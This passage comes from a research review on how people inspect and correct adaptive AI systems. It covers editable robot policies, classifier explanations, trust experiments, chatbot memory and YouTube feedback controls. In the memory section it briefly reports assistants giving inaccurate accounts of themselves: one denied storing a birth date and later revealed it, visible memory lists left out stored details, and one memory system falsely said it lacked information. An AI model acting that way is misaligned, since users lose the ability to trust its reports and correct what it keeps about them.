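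The fault may lie with the training method rather than with readable policies, because good readable policies existed that training had not found. The researchers also wrote two simple programs with explicit rules for the second kitchen, and both beat the network's score of 295. Two cooks using the first program, in which each worked alone, scored 306. Two using the second, in which they shared ingredients, scored 408. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because two copies of a program can follow the same plan perfectly, while a person may have a different plan.

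*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a policy tree as program code. One part of the tree predicts what the other player will do, and another chooses a response. The software tries the tree in the game, then the language model identifies a branch that caused problems and rewrites it. The software keeps the revision only if the score is at least as good as before.

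The researchers tested the tree with other software as its partner, in five Overcooked kitchens and from both starting positions. It had the highest average score in eight of the ten tests. It beat Fictitious Co-Play, the method behind the neural network in the 2024 study, in all ten. In the crowded Counter Circuit kitchen, it averaged 118 points from the first position, against 43 for Fictitious Co-Play. It did less well in Forced Coordination, where it scored 36 from the second position, against 61 for another network-based method.

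These results leave little reason to think that readable policies must start out worse, at least in a game with a small set of named facts and actions. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) also found comparable outcomes for people with rule-based partners and people with deep-learning partners. However, in Zhang and colleagues' method the language model revised the tree, so the scores do not show that users could revise it themselves. A tree that predicts another player may also be much larger than the two-leaf tree in the earlier study.

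Users who edit a good policy can also make it worse. In the 2024 study, the self-revising partner discarded changes that lowered its simulated score, but people who edited the tree had no such protection. A trial run before the next round would have revealed the partner that piles up onions and never cooks. The software should probably warn users rather than refuse the edit, since some may accept a lower score for a partner that works the way they like. A button to restore the previous tree would make experimenting less risky.

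### Giving instructions and reading back the strategy

People can also shape a policy through written instructions and demonstrations instead of drawing it, as they did with a simulated racing car in *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026). A language model uses instructions such as "slow down before turns" to select which facts the policy uses and how they connect. The software then sets the weights of those connections to match the person's driving. Users can read a summary of the resulting strategy, watch the car drive, and add or remove instructions and demonstrations.

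The researchers compared this with an ordinary neural network that learned from demonstrations alone, with 17 people in each group. On the training track under normal conditions, the cars had similar average speeds (51.5 and 49.6). The instructed cars needed just over half as much demonstration data. They were also significantly faster on new tracks (by 8.1), from awkward starting positions (by 8.5) and when the researchers added noise to the controls (by 11.0). Usability ratings were almost identical.

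Unlike the 2024 tree, this readable policy matched the network under normal conditions and outperformed it under other conditions. A policy that uses only a few relevant facts has an advantage when it learns from a few imperfect demonstrations, because it is less likely to copy the driver's mistakes.

The two groups differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much the summary contributed. One participant did use it well. The summary described sharp corners with a value called "border", and the participant then asked for maximum speed when the road was straight or "border<0.4". Whitneck had similarly taken the word "sense" from one of FEAST's answers. For the driving participant, the borrowed term led to the intended rule.

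The summary describes the structure of the policy and some fixed values, but not the weights learned from driving. If a user says "go fast" but demonstrates slow driving, the software treats the demonstrated speed as fast, so the summary might faithfully report a high target speed while the car drives slowly. People who used the system did not expect significantly better driving on new tracks than the other group did, although their cars did drive better there.

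### Controls for robots driven by large networks

A racing car's policy is easy to describe in rules when the car receives its speed and position as named values. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These policies are spread over a huge number of weights, so no user could edit them as a tree. Researchers have instead looked for a few controls that change such a network's behaviour in recognisable ways.

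In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) built the controls into a smaller network for a painting robot during training. The network received extra inputs between 0 and 1 for features such as brush height. During training, the software changed these inputs at random and rewarded the robot when a second network could infer their values from its behaviour. The robot therefore learned to respond visibly to the inputs while still completing the task.

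In a study, 23 people adjusted the height and angle of the robot's brush while it traced a heart or a house. Among them, 82% agreed that this gave them control, compared with 30% when they could only choose one of six fixed styles. Users could see the effect of each control in the paint without understanding the network, but they could adjust only the features that the designers had chosen.

Researchers later looked for controls inside networks that were already trained. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) identified neurons associated with concepts such as "slow" and "up". Activating them changed the speed or height of the robot's hand without retraining the network. Activating the "slow" neurons by a constant amount might interfere with the task, so *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a controller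 to vary the activation during a movement, balancing how closely the robot follows the concept against completing the task.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) searches for small groups of internal features that can redirect a robot to another object. The researchers add features until the group has at least 75% of the effect of replacing the network's whole internal state at the same point, then remove any unnecessary ones.

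An operator can apply or remove these controls, like overlays, without changing the weights. But an overlay specifies which actions it affects, while a neuron labelled "slow" may also affect behaviour that the label does not mention. A user would need to test the control in several situations to find out.

In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) let the user guide the movement more directly. Their network produces movements as a sequence of codes, and the software feeds the user's simple inputs into that sequence. The network continues from there, so the user can influence the direction while the network handles the finer movements. This corrects the current movement without changing the policy.

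In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), an operator watched a real robot following navigation instructions. If the robot committed to a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop, the operator changed the network's internal activity so that the robot wrote out its reasoning before acting. The robot recovered from 59.3% of failures this way, without retraining. The operator had to recognise each failure from the robot's movements, and the researchers call for methods to detect when to intervene.

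## Explaining and correcting a text classifier

Few of the robot studies separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of letting users correct the robot. The two are easier to separate with a text classifier, a program that sorts messages into folders, because researchers can test hundreds of people online and know the right folder for every message. A simple classifier can also show the actual causes of a decision, and users can change them directly.

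*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an approach called explanatory debugging, in which the program explains each prediction and the user corrects the explanation as well as the prediction. For example, an engineer called Alice wants emails from her colleague Bob to go to the sports folder if they mention hockey and to the project folder if they are about work. If she moves a hockey email to the sports folder without correcting the explanation, the program may learn to put all of Bob's emails there.

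### Principles for explanations and corrections

Users are meant to build their mental model over many rounds, with each correction changing the explanation they see next. Kulesza and colleagues set out further principles and applied them in EluciDebug, a prototype that looks like an email program. The first three principles in the table are about explanations, and the other four are about corrections.

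| Principle | Meaning | In EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The explanation describes the real model, not a simpler one | The size of each displayed word depends on the classifier's own probabilities |
| Complete | It covers everything the model uses | One panel lists all the words in use, and a chart shows the size of each folder |
| Not overwhelming | People can take it in | The classifier starts with only ten words |
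| Actionable | Users can change the model through the explanation | Users add or remove words, or drag a word's bar up or down |
| Reversible | Users can take back a harmful change | An undo button has no limit |
| Always honoured | The software does not disregard a correction | A user's adjustment keeps its influence as the classifier learns from more messages |
| Incremental | Users can see the small effects of each correction | Arrows mark changes in confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic has changed |

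It is usually hard to make an explanation both complete and brief. EluciDebug makes this easier by using a smaller model, so a complete explanation is still short. FEAST has too many settings to be explained completely in a short space, but its change reports do follow the last principle.

### Correcting one misleading word

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that scores each folder by multiplying probabilities. For a message containing two known words, the score is:

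P(folder) × P(word 1 | folder) × P(word 2 | folder)

P(folder) is the folder's share of the messages the classifier has learned from. The probability of a word given a folder is:

(occurrences of the word in the folder + 1) / (occurrences of all known words in the folder + number of known words)

The added 1 keeps a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the whole score to zero.

In an invented example, the hockey and baseball folders hold equal numbers of messages. The classifier uses ten words, which together occur 90 times in each folder, so the denominator of the fraction is 90 + 10 = 100. By chance, "tickets" has appeared five times, all in hockey messages. "Pitcher" has appeared three times, all in baseball messages. A new message about baseball contains each of these two words once.

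| | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "tickets" | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "pitcher" | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Score at first | 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0003 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0002 |
| Score after the user's correction | 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

At first, the classifier chooses hockey with 60% confidence. The explanation shows "tickets" in the colour for hockey, larger than "pitcher" in the colour for baseball. The user knows that both sports sell tickets and drags the hockey bar for that word down to the level of the baseball bar. The prediction flips to baseball, with 80% confidence. (The example treats the bar as setting the probability directly and ignores any small effect on other words.)

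Moving the message to the baseball folder would also have fixed this prediction, but "tickets" would still be about three times as likely in the hockey folder. If the folders stayed roughly equal in size, the classifier would put a later message whose only known word was "tickets" in the hockey folder with about 75% confidence. After the user's correction to the word, it would rate the two folders equally likely for that message.

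EluciDebug stores a user's adjustment by changing the 1 that the classifier adds to a word's count, as if the word had occurred more often in the folder. As real occurrences accumulate, they would otherwise outweigh the adjustment, so the software rescales it.

### What people gained from editing words

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The classifier had learned from five hockey and five baseball messages, and another 1,185 messages were unsorted. Participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages as hockey or baseball.

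| Average result | Labels only | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Final F1 score | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 if the classifier used every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Each correction in the full version helped about as much as two in the labels-only version, and users of the full version ended with better classifiers. This was partly because the labels-only classifier was restricted to ten words, while people with the full version added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2. When the researchers later let both classifiers use every word, the labels-only group did better because it had labelled almost four times as many messages, but it was never ahead after an equal number of actions.

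Explanatory debugging therefore suits situations where users make few corrections, such as robot-assisted feeding, where FEAST's two users made only 29 change requests in six meals.

The 52% gain in understanding should be interpreted with care. Participants had to explain the classifier's decision about each of 12 short messages. Those who had used the full version had a chart of important words during this test, so they could look up some of the answers. Most of their lead came from words with no obvious link to the topic, where the chart would help most.

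Users scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about folder size, although EluciDebug displayed it with every prediction. They could directly edit the words in the explanation but not the folder size, which may be why they paid less attention to it.

### Testing explanation and feedback separately

The full version of EluciDebug added explanations and word editing together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues separated these effects in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), using text about the same two sports. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, one using a classifier that was 76.5% accurate and the other using one that was 94.4% accurate.

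Participants reviewed 20 emails and imagined using the classifier to sort their boss's inbox. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. One third of participants gave no feedback, one third confirmed or corrected each label, and one third named three words the classifier should use. The software applied no feedback during the review, but participants expected an update afterwards.

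With the weaker classifier, these shares of participants agreed that using it would frustrate them:

| | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations increased frustration (F(1, 172) = 20.05, p < 0.001) and lowered trust. The chance to give feedback reduced frustration (F(2, 172) = 7.92, p < 0.001) and raised trust. Users were most frustrated with the version that explained its decisions but accepted no feedback, and least frustrated with the one that accepted feedback but gave no explanations.

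That doesn't necessarily count against explanations, because the highlighted words exposed poor reasoning, and people should trust a classifier less if it gets a quarter of emails wrong.

With the more accurate classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But asking participants to name words without showing them the classifier's own words reduced trust. Of these participants, 63% said they would trust the classifier, compared with 83% of those who named words and also saw explanations, and 90% of those who had neither explanations nor feedback.

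Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback to the weaker classifier. Accuracy rose to 86.2% with the suggested words and 83.6% with the corrected labels. Accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points depending on whether participants had seen explanations. In this task, people could name useful words from their knowledge of sport alone, but to lower the weight of "tickets", a user first has to find out that the classifier relies on it.

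Many people also expected the classifier to improve without help. Among those who gave the weaker classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong. One expected it to "take what it did wrong, learn from it". Only 13% of this group explained that the classifier had nothing to learn from. Someone with the same belief about a robot might wait for it to correct a wrong setting on its own.

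### Trust after correcting mistakes

Another experiment from the same year found that giving feedback could lower trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes and made 18 of the 90 results wrong.

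Some participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed the program would learn from these corrections after every 30 pictures. The others only judged whether each result was right and thought their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

People who corrected the boxes trusted the program less (F(1, 147) = 7.61, p < 0.01) and thought it less accurate (F(1, 147) = 6.99, p < 0.01), even when the program improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had worked to fix them. The effects were small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in estimated accuracy.

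The two groups differed in what they did and in whether they expected the program to learn. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these factors in an experiment with 107 people and a program whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Believing that the program was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes thought the program had changed more for the worse than people who did not, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in their accuracy estimates was just short of significance. The abstract reports a loss of trust, but among these face experiments only the 2020 one found a significant loss. The new experiment reused 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it was not fully independent of the earlier one.

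The same paper reports two experiments with a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. One had 144 participants from an online work platform and the other had 94 students. Everyone saw the five words that contributed most to each decision. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also edited the list of words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust in either experiment (p = 0.431 and p = 0.226).

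### What might reconcile these results

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and text to how subjective each task is. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting one fixes an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the program their own judgement.

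The sports experiments suggest another explanation. Choosing the best words for hockey is about as subjective as choosing them for history, yet people who chose hockey words without seeing the accurate classifier's own words trusted it less than people who gave no feedback. Everyone in the history and computer science experiments saw the classifier's words. These explanations may have prevented a loss of trust by making the purpose of the corrections clear. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that their text task offered more explanation than the face task and that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

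The system's accuracy may matter too. With the weaker sports classifier, the chance to give feedback raised trust, perhaps because people had already noticed many errors and welcomed a way to fix them. Asking people to correct a classifier that is nearly always right might instead make them look for faults.

The studies also differed in whether people could see what their corrections did. EluciDebug updated its predictions immediately, and people rated the full version more helpful than the labels-only one (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6) without reporting a higher workload. In the later experiments, the software never used the feedback during the task. Even when the face program seemed to improve, participants could not connect the improvement to a particular correction.

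To settle the question, researchers could vary the explanations and the type of correction within one task, using a classifier that actually learns from corrections and shows what each one changed. They should also let people choose when to give feedback. Participants in the trust experiments had to respond to every item, while FEAST's users made requests only when they wanted a change. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

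### Improvement that had not happened

Participants in the text experiments thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, although it got 80% right in every round. Honeycutt and colleagues had not expected this. They first suspected the order of the passages, so they balanced it in the student experiment, but they found the same effect. The students also rated the program's words as more relevant by the end.

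People who gave no feedback shared this impression, so it did not depend on believing that the program was using their corrections. They may have grown used to its reasoning, as Honeycutt and colleagues suggest. For those who did give feedback, the software paused for 45 seconds between rounds, supposedly to update itself. Nothing had changed, but participants saw no report from which they could have learned this.

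This is a serious problem for users who judge an adaptive robot by how much it seems to improve, because they may stop correcting a mistake too early. In the face experiment, people made the opposite error and thought a program that had not changed was getting worse.

### Accepting a wrong explanation

Corrections also depend on people noticing when an explanation is wrong. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this with 713 people in two studies (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, 2025). Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed which part of the image had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place.

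The researchers wanted to know whether early successes would make people careless about later errors, as earlier research had suggested. In the first study, the box was right in 60% of pictures overall, but accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed constant for a third group. The order of errors had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the classifier within a session, and no effect on their reported trust. The corrections were generally satisfactory.

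These results are encouraging, but a misplaced box is unusually easy to check because the user can see the face in the picture. Honeycutt and colleagues regard such a box more as part of the program's answer than as an explanation of it. A FEAST user who reads that the fork's speed is now "high" has nothing on the screen to check this against.

People seem to be less careful with written explanations. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises research in which people believed plausible long explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. A longer change report could therefore make a FEAST user more confident in a setting the language model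 had misunderstood.

Editing an explanation makes people engage with it more actively. *Editable XAI* gave 43 people decision trees for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read the trees, 14 could edit them, and 14 could edit them with suggestions from the software. Both editing groups predicted the AI's decisions better than the reading group, partly because the AI then followed rules they had written themselves. "I know the rule well because I created it," one participant said.

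The study warns that editing can reinforce wrong reasoning when people know little about the subject, as most would with heart disease. Some participants also deferred to the software's suggestions. One kept adding the age of a house to the rules, saw the software reject it each time, and concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Another accepted a complete restructuring of their tree because the software's version was more complex.

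Presenting the same information in two forms may help people notice errors, but only if the forms can conflict. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict, but that two wrong explanations together can doubly mislead them. This is another reason for a robot to display the stored values next to the language model's summary.

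## User profiles and controls in chat assistants and recommender feeds

People who use a chat assistant or a video site may not know that the software has built a profile of them, whereas people who edit a text classifier's words know that they are correcting something. Chat assistants and video sites adapt to far more people than any home robot does, usually without the user asking for a change. A user who gets an odd answer or an unwanted video has to work out whether the software stored something wrong, inferred something wrong or failed to apply an earlier correction.

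### Reading a chatbot's guess about the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to show users this picture. The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Each layer of the model represents each piece of text in a conversation as a list of 5,120 numbers. The researchers wanted to know whether these lists contained a guess about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

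They had no suitable set of real conversations, so they got language models to play users of known types, such as an older adult or someone with a college degree. This produced 13,900 conversations. To read the guess, they added an unfinished sentence to the end of each one, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and took the numbers at its last word. They then trained linear probes. A probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

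p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is the list of numbers and θ is the list of weights. Suppose x has only two numbers, (1, 0.5), and the probe for "female" has the weights (2, −1). The total is 1.5, so p is 82%, which the dashboard would display as the model's confidence.

On conversations that they had kept out of the training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. This shows that the network contains information about the user, but the answers might not depend on it. To find out, the researchers changed the numbers while the model was replying:

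new x = x + N·v

The direction v came from a second set of probes, and N sets the size of the push. In the example, a push of 2 in the direction (−1, 0) changes x to (−1, 0.5), and p falls to 8%.

For each attribute, the researchers asked the model 30 questions, answered twice, while pushing it towards two contrasting types of user, such as high and low status. GPT-4 then tried to match each pair of answers to the two types. It matched 93% to 100% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate fell to 80% to 93% when the researchers pushed along the weights of the original probes, so the probes that were best at reading the model's guess about the user were not the best for changing it.

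The model's guesses about a user could seriously affect its answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said no direct flights were available. Someone using an ordinary chatbot could not have known that this answer depended on a guess about their income.

### What people did with the dashboard

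The researchers' prototype displayed the top guess for each attribute beside the chat, with a percentage. Users could override a guess by "pinning" a value, such as male, and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, one with the display for another, and one with the display and controls for the third.

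After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

Seeing the chatbot's guess about them could help users even when the guess was wrong. One man noticed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the display accurately showed the chatbot's mistaken assumption about the user. For correcting the chatbot, an accurate display of its assumption matters more than a correct assumption, because users already know their own gender.

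Pinning also let people test the chatbot for bias. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three people got more detailed answers with their gender set to male than with it set to female. Nearly half the participants found a biased response this way. But these were informal comparisons of single answers, and a chatbot often words its answer differently when asked the same question twice. The researchers avoided this variation in their own 30-question test by making the model always choose its most likely next word.

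Participants wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them (6.1 out of 7) and to control them (6.0), though five people found seeing them uncomfortable. Trust rose when the guesses were right and often fell when participants discovered stereotypes, much as highlighted words lowered trust in the weaker sports classifier. The study collected opinions and remarks, so it does not show whether the dashboard led to better advice.

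### What chat assistants store and show

The dashboard showed a guess the network made during a single conversation. Leading assistants now also have a memory that carries information from earlier chats into later ones, and users can read some of it as ordinary text. The table draws on the companies' help pages: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026; Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of August 2026; and Google's page on personalisation in Gemini, as of March 2026, which may have changed since. The entry on Gemini's label comes from Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

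| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can see | A summary of remembered information; sources below some answers | A list of topics; links to past chats used in an answer | A "Previous chats" label below answers that used them |
| How they can change its effect | Correct the summary or a saved memory, or say so in a chat | Edit a topic, or say so in a chat | Turn personalisation off for a chat, or rerun an answer without it |
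| How they can delete a fact | Delete the saved memory, the chat and any other source | Delete the topic; deleting only the chat leaves it in place | Delete the chats and disconnect the app that contains the fact |
| Limits the company states | The summary may omit details, and the sources may omit factors | None for the list, which supposedly contains everything remembered | The label may be wrong; changes in a connected app may take days to have an effect |

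OpenAI offers two forms of memory. The older one is a list of separate items that users can check one by one. The newer one is a broader summary that the software keeps rewriting, so it may change between visits. On some plans, saved memories have a version history, which FEAST's settings lacked.

Claude's memory includes something close to FEAST's change reports. By default, it does not store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. If the user turns on storage for these topics, a notice appears each time Claude saves such information, and Claude also tells the user when the rules prevent it from saving something. Anthropic describes these notices only for sensitive topics, although Claude also saves information about ordinary topics on its own.

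Users especially need such notices because they rarely ask an assistant to remember something. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from people who had requested and donated their own data. Only 4% followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's statement "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A FEAST user who sends a request expects a result and can look for it, but someone chatting about a bad week at work has no reason to check whether the assistant has stored anything.

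Of these controls, Gemini's option to rerun an answer without personalisation is the closest to pinning a guess on the dashboard. The user can see roughly what difference personalisation made, but cannot tell which memory was responsible, because the option turns off all personalisation at once.

Users can also ask Gemini which information it used. In July 2026, Android Authority found an unreleased "Personal snapshot" entry in Google's app that sent Gemini the question "What do you know about me?" instead of opening a stored list. Gemini would generate the reply, with the same risk of error as FEAST's answers about its settings.

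### Whether the visible memory is complete

In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), several participants thought that an assistant's memory lasted for a single conversation. Some started a new chat to reset an assistant that was stuck on a flawed instruction. But a new chat won't clear the instruction if the assistant has saved it, and the user may not think to look in the memory settings.

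Users who do look will mostly find things they said, as Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the ChatGPT memories came directly from what the user had written. The assistant's answers give users little help in spotting the other 16%. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that a familiar reply does not show whether it is based on the user's words, the system's inference or something the system said earlier.

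An accurate list can still be incomplete. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested this in *FORGETMENOT*, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, chose unusual values that an assistant could not easily guess, and mentioned the details in ordinary conversations. They then deleted the chats but kept the stored memory, read the memory page where there was one, and asked the assistant about each detail.

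Among the reported results, ChatGPT had stored the largest share of the details, 81%, and Claude the smallest, 31%. On average, the visible memory contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. In one case, ChatGPT revealed information about drug use that did not appear on its memory page. In another, Copilot was asked directly and said it had not stored the user's birth date, but then gave the date in response to a different prompt.

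The gap could be larger than 20%, because the researchers could count only what they found. It could also be smaller, if some details came from deleted chats that were still in the system. Jarin and colleagues collected their data in June and July 2026, so the results for Claude probably describe an older version of its memory than the topic list that Anthropic's August page presents as complete.

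None of this shows which memories shape a particular answer. Dash and colleagues compared memories with conversations, and Jarin and colleagues compared what users could see with what the assistants had stored. ChatGPT's list of sources addresses the question directly, but when it launched in May 2026, VentureBeat pointed out that it showed only some of the context behind a response. To check such a list, researchers could remove one memory at a time and generate several answers with and without it. If the answers stayed the same after they removed a listed memory, or changed after they removed an unlisted one, the list would be misleading.

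### Asking an assistant to forget

A user who finds a wrong memory may ask the assistant to forget it. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) shows why forgetting is difficult. In its example, a user mentions buying another bicycle and now owning four, and the assistant repeats the total in its reply. If the software deletes only the user's message, the reply still contains the number. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes the same problem with a user's location, which later messages still reveal after the software deletes the messages that state it.

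ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact but leaves the source of that fact in place. This may be enough for a user who finds a subject painful, but it removes the most obvious sign, for a user correcting a mistake, that the assistant still has the wrong information.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested how several research systems that give language models a memory handle requests to forget. With most of them, the request changed nothing in the store. The simplest one saved the request as another piece of conversation. LangMem, by contrast, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address. Another system deleted nothing but often answered "I don't have that information", even about things the user wanted to keep. A user checking on a deletion would take that reply to mean that it had worked.

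These failures involve scope, as does Whitneck's request for a button. Leftover information could also mislead FEAST's language model, because its earlier answers may still contain an old speed.

Full deletion on commercial assistants works better. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories and waited 48 hours. The five assistants then revealed much less than before, but each still revealed something. Delay may explain some of this, since OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems. The researchers would have to repeat the test some weeks later to find out.

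### YouTube's feedback buttons

A video feed gives users even less to inspect. They see the recommendations and a few buttons for objecting to them, but no list of the tastes the software has inferred. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for the non-profit Mozilla, used data from 22,722 volunteers to investigate YouTube's buttons.

In the experiment described in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, a different one for each group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the control group, it sent nothing.

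The researchers then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants rated about 40,000 pairs, counting a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The estimated rate of bad recommendations in the control group was 2.3%. The table gives Mozilla's figures for the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented. The last column applies those shares to the 2.3% rate. It is only an illustration, because the hand-rated pairs were not a representative sample of all recommendations.

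| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad recommendations left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 |
| Not interested | 11% | 20 |
| Dislike | 12% | 20 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 16 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 13 |

All four signals had some effect, but the weakest effects were too small for any user to measure. If each recommendation were independent, a user would need about 27,000 recommendations with "Not interested" and 27,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. For "Don't recommend channel", they would need about 1,500 of each.

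This may explain why people's impressions varied so much. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*, 39.3% of those surveyed had seen no change after using YouTube's controls, 27.6% said the unwanted videos had stopped, and 23% had mixed results. Some of them may have experienced the same small effect but described it differently because, by chance, they had been shown more or fewer unwanted videos that week.

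"Don't recommend channel" is easier to judge because it sounds like an instruction, so even one later recommendation from that channel suggests that the button failed. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the rejected video's channel, compared with about 0.1% with the button. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, which could have cancelled their request, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

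YouTube responded that its controls deliberately "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. Part of the gap therefore arose because some users wrongly expected "Not interested" to remove a subject, and the button's label did little to correct this. The experiment is four years old, and YouTube may have changed how it uses these signals.

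Mozilla also found signs that people give more feedback when it takes one click. Volunteers with the extra button sent about 80 signals per 1,000 videos watched, against 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was not statistically significant, because a few people sent a very large number of signals. Among people who had sent 50 signals or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant. An easier button would help users of "Don't recommend channel" more than users of "Not interested", because extra clicks on "Not interested" would still have little effect.

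### Controls that satisfy people without working

People may like a control even if it does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied social media feeds with settings whose effects were hard to judge. Viewers were more satisfied when the feed had a control, whether or not it worked. One control was a slider for the popularity of posts, and its non-working version put posts in random order. People often blamed themselves when the results did not match what they expected.

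Self-blame makes it much harder for users to correct a system, because a user who thinks they used a control badly will try it again or give up instead of concluding that it is broken.

A larger study has since found a much weaker effect on satisfaction. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with either no control, a working popularity slider, a slider that showed random selections of posts, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. Having a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points, compared with about 1 point on a 7-point scale for the fake slider in the earlier study. A follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users also found a small effect.

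One reason is that only about 30% of participants used the slider. Those who did felt slightly more in control and therefore slightly more satisfied, but just having it on the screen made no difference to the rest. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people's expectations produced the effect.

Their results also suggest that asking users about a control may not reveal whether it works. The working slider increased the feeling of control no more than the fake one did, so a designer could not have used these ratings to identify the broken slider. However, the estimates are uncertain, and users had only a minute to notice a pattern. Whitneck and Howe's high ratings for FEAST's adaptability are more convincing because the log also describes changes that took effect during the meals.

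### Where feeds and feeding robots differ

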